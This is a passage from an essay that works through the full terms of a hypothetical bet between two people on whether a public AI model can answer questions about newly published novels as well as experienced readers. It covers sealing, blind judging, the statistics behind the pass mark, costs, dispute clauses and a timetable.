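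Small changes in wording can also change a model's answer. In *My Bet*, Alexander gave GPT-3 a prompt about someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, and it answered that the person spoke fluent Spanish. When he reworded the prompt to make it clearer that he wanted a logical inference, it answered "English". The new wording was arguably fairer, but he wrote it after seeing the first answer, which in a bet would give one side a second attempt.

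Ben should therefore seal his final prompt before the test, along with the model's name, its settings and any extra software, so that Ana can check afterwards that he added no hints about the stories. The model's tools should be comparable to the graduates'. If the graduates get only the story, notes and a dictionary, a model that can search the web for literary criticism has an advantage. But Ben could fairly let the model write notes to itself before answering.

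A spending limit should cover everything the model does on a question, including unseen drafts. In First Proof's second batch, ProofCouncil cost about 27 times as much to run as ChatGPT and passed one more problem. If Ben claims that any member of the public could get such answers, a few dollars per question is a reasonable limit. If he claims only that AI can produce them at some price, he can ask for a higher limit and pay the cost himself.

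## A full set of terms for one bet, worked through

Ana and Ben's first draft left many terms undecided. The terms below show what a finished contract might look like, though nobody has made this bet. The dispute is whether a public AI model can answer questions about newly published novels as well as paid, experienced readers can.

The bet uses novels instead of the first draft's commissioned stories because nobody can accuse a novelist of writing for one side. Marcus and Brundage's bet includes a similar task, but Metaculus forecasters were almost certain that AI would complete a loose version of it by 2030, which left little to bet on. Requiring the model to do as well as people leaves more room for disagreement.

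The evidence so far doesn't settle the question. For *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), Karpinska, Thai and colleagues had readers write 1,001 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about 67 books, nearly all of them new. Other readers checked 152 single claims and agreed with the answer key on 148. The best model, GPT-4o, got both claims right in 55.8% of the pairs it attempted, but the models tested are long out of date. For *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025), Thai and Iyyer gave models a whole book and a piece of criticism with a quotation missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the quotation 62.5% of the time and beat human experts, but the books included classics such as *The Great Gatsby*, which the model had almost certainly seen in training.

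*Narrative World Model* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, when shown the relevant chapter, answered all 176 of its questions about fiction, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro missed one. Opus had also adjudicated the benchmark, so its perfect score is less impressive than Gemini's near-perfect one. Models can evidently find facts in a novel when given the right chapter. Ana can still doubt that they explain a character as well as a good reader does, because none of these studies had blind judges compare models' explanations with readers'.

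### The terms of the test

| Clause | Terms | Past problem it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Result | Ben wins if the model scores at least 95 points in 200 comparisons with readers. Otherwise Ana wins. | Marcus and Brundage never defined "Pulitzer-caliber". |
| 2. Model | On 1 June 2028 Ben names one model that anyone can buy, and one reserve. | Alexander needed a Google employee to run a model that the public couldn't use. |
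| 3. Novels | A public lottery picks 20 English-language novels that first appeared, in any form, in July or August 2028. None is longer than 200,000 words. | Caplan suspected that GPT-4 had trained on an exam he had posted online. |
| 4. Questions | For each novel, a paid reader writes ten questions about motives, relationships and consequences, and lists the facts a good answer must get right. A second reader checks them. | In Alexander's cat prompt, either the man or the cat could be wearing the top hat. |
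| 5. Sealing | The organiser publishes one hash of the question file before anyone answers. | Marcus and Davis kept no record of the GPT-3 prompts they dropped. |
| 6. Model's answers | The model gets the full novel and one question at a time. It answers once, without web access, for at most $5. Ben seals his prompt beforehand. | Vitor regretted giving the model ten tries per prompt. |
| 7. Readers | The organiser draws 20 readers by lot from volunteers who finished at least 25 novels in the past year. Each answers questions on one novel. | Crowd workers scored 35% on the MMLU exam and experts 90%, so the choice of people could decide a bet. |
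| 8. Format | Every answer is 60 to 120 words of plain text. The organiser makes the punctuation uniform. | Some people picked out Daniel Dennett's answers by clues such as first names. |
| 9. Judges | Five people who have already read the novel vote in a supervised room, without devices. They don't know who wrote which answer. | Caplan marks the exams in his own bet and knows which answers are the AI's. |
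| 10. Scoring | Each judge prefers one answer or neither, but can't prefer an answer that gets a listed fact wrong to one that doesn't. Three votes win the pair and earn one point. Any other split is a tie, worth half a point. | Surge AI's ten raters split 5–5 on the best llama picture. |
| 11. Check on the blinding | After voting, the judges guess which answers came from the model. If more than 75% of guesses are right, a new panel votes. | In experiments, readers who knew which text was the AI's chose it less often. |
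| 12. Stakes | Ben risks $11,000 and Ana risks $9,000. | A reader took Barnett and Besiroglu's 3:1 odds the wrong way round. |

### Books, readers and judges

Ana and Ben need new novels because models can recognise old ones even when they are disguised. An earlier benchmark used well-known novels with the names swapped, but Karpinska and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo recognised the originals and spotted the changes. They also found that models did substantially worse on speculative fiction with a lot of world-building. The novels are chosen by lottery because Ana would otherwise pick twenty fantasy epics.

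The judges also need to know the novels, and paying them to read could easily become the largest expense. The books in that study averaged about 98,600 words, or six and a half hours of reading at 250 words a minute. With five judges for each of 20 novels, the reading alone would take 650 hours. Karpinska and colleagues avoided this cost by asking people which new books they had already read. Ana and Ben can do the same if the organiser first recruits a large pool of keen readers. A novel enters the lottery only if at least eight of them have read it, which provides a question writer, a checker, five judges and a spare. Ana and Ben should state in the terms that this rule favours popular novels.

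Easy questions would help Ben. If the model and the reader both give good answers, the judges will often call a tie, and every tie moves the score towards 50%. 120 ties would give the model 60 points, so it would need to win only 35 of the other 80 pairs (44%). With 160 ties, it would need 15 of 40 (38%). Ana should therefore insist that at least half the questions require evidence from across the whole book. That is realistic, since Karpinska and colleagues found that 47.9% of a sample of their pairs required such evidence. Models got 41.6% of those pairs right, compared with 59.8% of pairs that depended on a sentence or two.

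Ben should insist that the model gets the full text. In *Narrative World Model*, Opus answered 17.6% of the questions correctly when a standard search tool chose its passages, and 89.8% when a better one did. *SagaScale* (2026), a test built from full-length novels, reports that supplying the whole text can beat searching by a large margin. The length limit in clause 3 matters for the same reason. GPT-4o could attempt only 617 of the 1,001 pairs in Karpinska and colleagues' study because the other books were too long for it.

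Published reports on tests often give few details about the conditions people worked under. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on tests of models that handle images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Ana and Ben's readers get a month with a printed copy of the book, then two and a half hours in a supervised room to answer ten questions, using the book and their notes. They promise not to read reviews.

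"Experienced" also needs a definition. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), the expert readers had postgraduate writing degrees, on the theory that a good writer is probably a good reader. Ben's claim is about people who read a lot, so a minimum number of novels read fits it better. The organiser should also publish the details about the readers that *STREAM (ChemBio)* specifies.

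New novels don't make the model's prose harder to recognise. Desai and colleagues, in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested two models on stories that appeared after their training ended, and the models identified the authors about as well as they had for other fiction. The judges therefore have to leave their phones outside, so that they can't ask a model who wrote an answer. For two of the novels, a second reader also answers the questions, which gives 20 pairs of human answers for checking the judges. These pairs don't count towards the score.

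At $25 an hour, the work would cost roughly:

| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 22 readers, nine hours each | 198 | $4,950 |
| Writing and checking the questions | 100 | $2,500 |
| Judging, including the human pairs | 110 | $2,750 |
| Organising | 40 | $1,000 |
| Total | 448 | $11,200 |

Books, bonuses for readers and the model's answers could bring the total to about $13,000. Karpinska and colleagues spent only $3,330 on their whole dataset, mainly because they didn't pay anyone to read a novel. Ana and Ben need a sponsor, such as a literary magazine, or much larger stakes.

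### Why the model needs 95 points

With a non-inferiority margin of 10 points, Ben must show that the model's true win rate, counting ties as half, is above 40%.

Results on the same novel are related, so if the correlation within a novel is 0.05, the 200 questions are worth

200 / (1 + 9 × 0.05) ≈ 138

independent ones. For a one-sided 95% test, the model's share of the points must be at least

0.40 + 1.645 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 138) ≈ 0.469,

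which is 93.7 points out of 200. That rounds up to 94, and the terms add one more point because the formula is an approximation.

A model exactly as good as the readers would then pass about 72% of the time, since 47.5% is 0.59 standard errors below 50%. A model whose true win rate is 40% would pass about 4% of the time. The stakes need to reflect that Ben has a 28% chance of losing even if the model is as good as the readers, while Ana has only a small risk of losing if it is clearly worse.

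The correlation of 0.05 is the least well-supported number here. Each novel has one reader, and a tired or careless reader could lose ten comparisons in a row. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) used the same kind of correction for 13 repeated runs of each programming task. Its correction factors ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, which correspond to correlations of about 0.12 to 0.95. Repeated runs of one task should resemble each other more than ten different questions about a novel do, so 0.95 is a poor guide, but even 0.12 is more than double the correlation Ana and Ben assumed.

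If the correlation were 0.2, the 200 questions would give only as much information as 71 independent ones. A model with a true win rate of 40% would then reach 95 points about 10% of the time. To get that risk back below 5%, Ana would need a pass mark of 100, and a model equal to the humans would pass only half the time. She could reasonably ask for a small pilot before agreeing to assume a correlation of 0.05. The pass mark should be a fixed number once they sign, because the loser could dispute a formula that depends on the results.

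### Changing the margin or the number of novels

To see how the design affects the odds, suppose the true win rate can only be 40%, 50% or 60%. Ana assigns these rates probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, while Ben assigns them 10%, 40% and 50%. Each can then calculate the probability that the model passes, and would expect to break even on a bet whose odds imply that probability.

| Design, with ten questions per novel | Points needed | An equal model passes | A model at 40% passes | Ana's probability that Ben wins | Ben's probability that he wins | Halfway between |
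|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 novels, 10-point margin | 95 of 200 | 72% | 4% | 34% | 79% | 56% |
| 20 novels, 5-point margin | 105 of 200 | 28% | 0.1% | 18% | 59% | 39% |
| 20 novels, 15-point margin | 85 of 200 | 96% | 27% | 55% | 91% | 73% |
| 10 novels, 10-point margin | 51 of 100 | 43% | 3% | 24% | 64% | 44% |
| 40 novels, 10-point margin | 181 of 400 | 94% | 4% | 41% | 88% | 64% |

The stakes in clause 12 imply a probability of 55%, which is close to halfway between Ana's and Ben's probabilities for the first design. At those stakes Ben expects to gain about $4,800 and Ana about $4,200. If they had to split the $13,000 cost of the test, both would expect to lose money. Without a sponsor, they would need to stake more than about $31,000 between them for the bet to be worthwhile.

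Changing the margin changes each side's expected gain. If Ana talks Ben into a 5-point margin and the stakes stay the same, his expected gain falls to about $900. With a 15-point margin, Ana would roughly break even by her own estimates, so she should ask Ben to risk more.

Halving the number of novels to ten saves money but hurts Ben. The rule still protects Ana from a model at 40%, but an equal model's chance of passing drops from 72% to 43%. Fair stakes for ten novels would be closer to $8,900 from Ben and $11,100 from Ana. Adding questions about the same books helps less than adding books. Twenty questions on each of 20 novels are worth about 205 independent questions, while ten on each of 40 novels are worth about 276.

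### Disputes and payment

| Clause | Terms | Past problem it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 13. Resolver | The terms name a resolver and two reserves, who have all agreed in writing. If none can serve, a named university department appoints someone. | Alexander couldn't reach the man who had been grading his pictures. |
| 14. Void questions | A bettor can challenge a question after seeing it and its list of facts, but before seeing any answers or votes. The resolver voids it if it is ambiguous or has no defensible answer. The pass mark becomes 47.5% of the remaining points. With fewer than 180 questions left, both get their stakes back. | Under Caplan's terms, an older exam replaces a flawed one, and the AI may have seen it. |
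| 15. Refusals and failures | If the model refuses to answer, it loses the pair. If the service breaks down, the organiser keeps trying for 48 hours. | Two Gemini models refused about 48% of Karpinska and colleagues' requests. |
| 16. Withdrawn model | The reserve model takes over. If neither is available, both bettors get their stakes back. | OpenAI dropped a risk category, and a forecasting question about it went unanswered. |
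| 17. Announcement | Neither bettor announces a result until the resolver has signed it. Both then publish the same short statement. | Alexander announced a win without asking Vitor and had to retract it. |
| 18. Early concession | Either bettor can concede in writing at any time and pay in full. | The Alexander–Vitor terms had no rule for settling early. |
| 19. Death or illness | The bettor's estate or representative takes over. | Under Caplan's terms, his heirs keep the money even if he is the one who dies. |
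| 20. Amendments | Both bettors must sign any change, and they can make none after Ben names the model. | Alexander and Vitor gave different accounts of whether they had agreed to let robots replace people in the prompts. |
| 21. Escrow | An agent holds the $20,000 in an account that earns interest. The winner gets the interest too. | Barnett admitted a careless mistake in an inflation adjustment. |
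| 22. Record | Both bettors, the resolver and two public web archives keep the signed terms. | Several paraphrases of Litt's bet were circulating before he conceded. |

The rule on refusals can greatly change a result. In Karpinska and colleagues' test, Gemini Pro 1.5 answered 514 of 1,001 pairs and got 247 right, or 48.1%. Counting its refusals as failures would have lowered the score to 24.7%. The refusals were probably due to copyright, which has no bearing on how well the model reads. But Ben's claim is about a model that the public can use, so he should bear the risk of refusals. He can reduce it by trying the model on a few recent novels before he names it. The organiser should also ask the publishers for permission to use their books.

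A reader who offered to take Barnett and Besiroglu's bet wanted it to lapse if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. Another reader asked whether OpenAI had already done so by holding GPT-4 back for months of testing, and the first reader wasn't sure. Ana and Ben leave out such a clause. If companies delay their models, Ben is more likely to lose, and he should allow for that in the odds.

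The agreed statement in clause 17 might read: "In November 2028 this model scored so many points out of 200 against 20 experienced readers of new novels." Both sides can add what they think it means. A joint statement won't prevent a quarrel like the one between Marcus and Alexander over what their bet had shown, but it will let readers separate the result from the commentary.

The ban on late amendments is strict. The Kapor–Kurzweil rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* allow changes if the existing rules prove inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent. That flexibility makes sense for a 27-year bet, but in a two-year bet the losing side could use "unfair" as a reason to reopen the terms.

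Conceding before October 2028, when most of the spending starts, keeps costs low for everyone. A bettor who concedes because the outcome looks obvious gives up any chance of a surprise win, but the other side could offer to return the money if somebody runs the test anyway. Ted Seides, who had bet against Warren Buffett on hedge funds, conceded in May 2017, months before the bet was due to end.

*Long Term Bets* (2019) describes three ways to secure payment. Friends can confirm the bet by email and trust each other. People with more at stake can put money in a joint investment account. Those with little trust can use Long Bets, a charity registry that takes half of the investment returns, which by the post's estimate is 41% of the final sum on a 30-year bet. The registry also accepts only even odds, so it wouldn't suit Ana and Ben. Buffett did not let the registry hold his stake. According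 to Gwern, the original $640,000 went into a US Treasury bond and later into shares of Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway.

Escrow makes sense for Ana and Ben because $9,000 is enough to strain a friendship. It also removes the need for an inflation formula. Well-known people may be able to rely on honour, as the bettors in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* do with up to $200,000 from one person. Anyone who does the same should also copy their inflation clause. But that document records the negotiation only as links to five posts on X, which the people who wrote them could delete. Ana and Ben should save copies of the messages in which they agreed the terms, and check that the bet is legal where they live.

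### Timetable

Caplan once forgot when one of his bets ended, so Ana, Ben and the resolver should put these dates in their calendars when they sign.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Ana and Ben sign, pay the escrow agent and archive the terms. |
| 1 June 2028 | Ben names the model and the reserve, both already on sale. |
| July and August 2028 | Publishers bring out the eligible novels. |
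| 2 October 2028 | The organiser lists the novels that at least eight people in the pool have read. The next public lottery draw selects 20. |
| October 2028 | Writers and checkers prepare the questions while the readers read. |
| 3 November 2028 | The organiser publishes the hash of the questions, and Ben publishes the hash of his prompt. |
| 6 to 17 November 2028 | The readers answer. The model answers on the last day. |
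| 31 December 2028 | Last day for any repeat after a technical failure. |
| January 2029 | The judges vote and then guess which answers came from the model. |
| 1 to 14 February 2029 | Ana and Ben can challenge questions. |
| 19 February 2029 | The organiser reveals who wrote each answer and counts the points. |
| 5 March 2029 | Ana and Ben publish the result, and the escrow agent pays the winner. |

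More than a year passes before Ben names the model, so the bet tests his forecast as well as the technology. The organiser should not show Ana or Ben the votes until the period for challenges ends.

### One-page checklist

Before signing a capability bet, both sides should be able to tick every line:

- [ ] One sentence states who wins, with a number and a date.
- [ ] The terms say which models count and who picks one.
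- [ ] The model can't have seen the questions or the material they are about.
- [ ] Someone without a stake writes the questions, and a second person checks them.
- [ ] A single dated hash covers the questions and marking rules.
- [ ] The terms fix the model's prompt, tools, attempts and budget.
- [ ] The terms say who the humans are, what they earn, and how much time and help they get.
- [ ] The judges know the subject and can't see or look up who wrote what.
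- [ ] Everyone knows what a tie, a refusal and a blank answer are worth.
- [ ] Both sides have worked out how often a model that deserves to pass would fail, and the reverse.
- [ ] The resolver has agreed to serve, and so has a reserve.
- [ ] The terms cover void questions, withdrawn models and early concession.
- [ ] Each side's payment is a sum in dollars, and somebody holds the money or both accept the risk.
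- [ ] Nobody can announce a result alone.
- [ ] At least two copies exist that neither bettor can change.

### A version for $100

Ana and Ben can bet $100 each at even odds, with five friends helping. They pick a model, wait a month, and randomly choose 20 stories of about 1,000 words that online magazines have published since the model's release. One friend writes a question about each story and seals the file by emailing everyone its hash. A second friend, who reads a lot, answers the questions with the stories at hand, and the model answers them once. Ana copies all the answers into one plain document in random order while someone who isn't judging watches. The other three friends then read the stories and vote on each pair of answers, and a tie counts as half a point. Ben wins with at least 10 points out of 20.

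Reading all the stories takes about 80 minutes. The whole test takes perhaps 12 hours of the friends' time, and the loser can buy them dinner in return.

This version can't show whether a model keeps track of a character over 300 pages, which may be what Ana doubts. It has only one human reader, so it compares the model with that friend rather than with experienced readers in general. The judges may recognise their friend's writing, which weakens the blinding. Because the sample is small, a model with a true win rate of 40% would win the bet about a quarter of the time, compared with 4% in the full version, and a model at 60% would lose about 13% of the time. These risks are tolerable for $100, as long as neither bettor treats a narrow result as proof.

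Ana and Ben could avoid judges by using pairs of true and false claims, as Karpinska and colleagues did. At $3 to $5 a pair, 20 pairs about a new novel would cost $60 to $100, and anyone could score the answers in a minute. But people get nearly all such claims right, so even an excellent model could do little better than match them. Karpinska and colleagues also found that models often gave inaccurate explanations for correct answers. The bet would miss those mistakes, which matter because Ana and Ben were arguing about whether models understand what they read.
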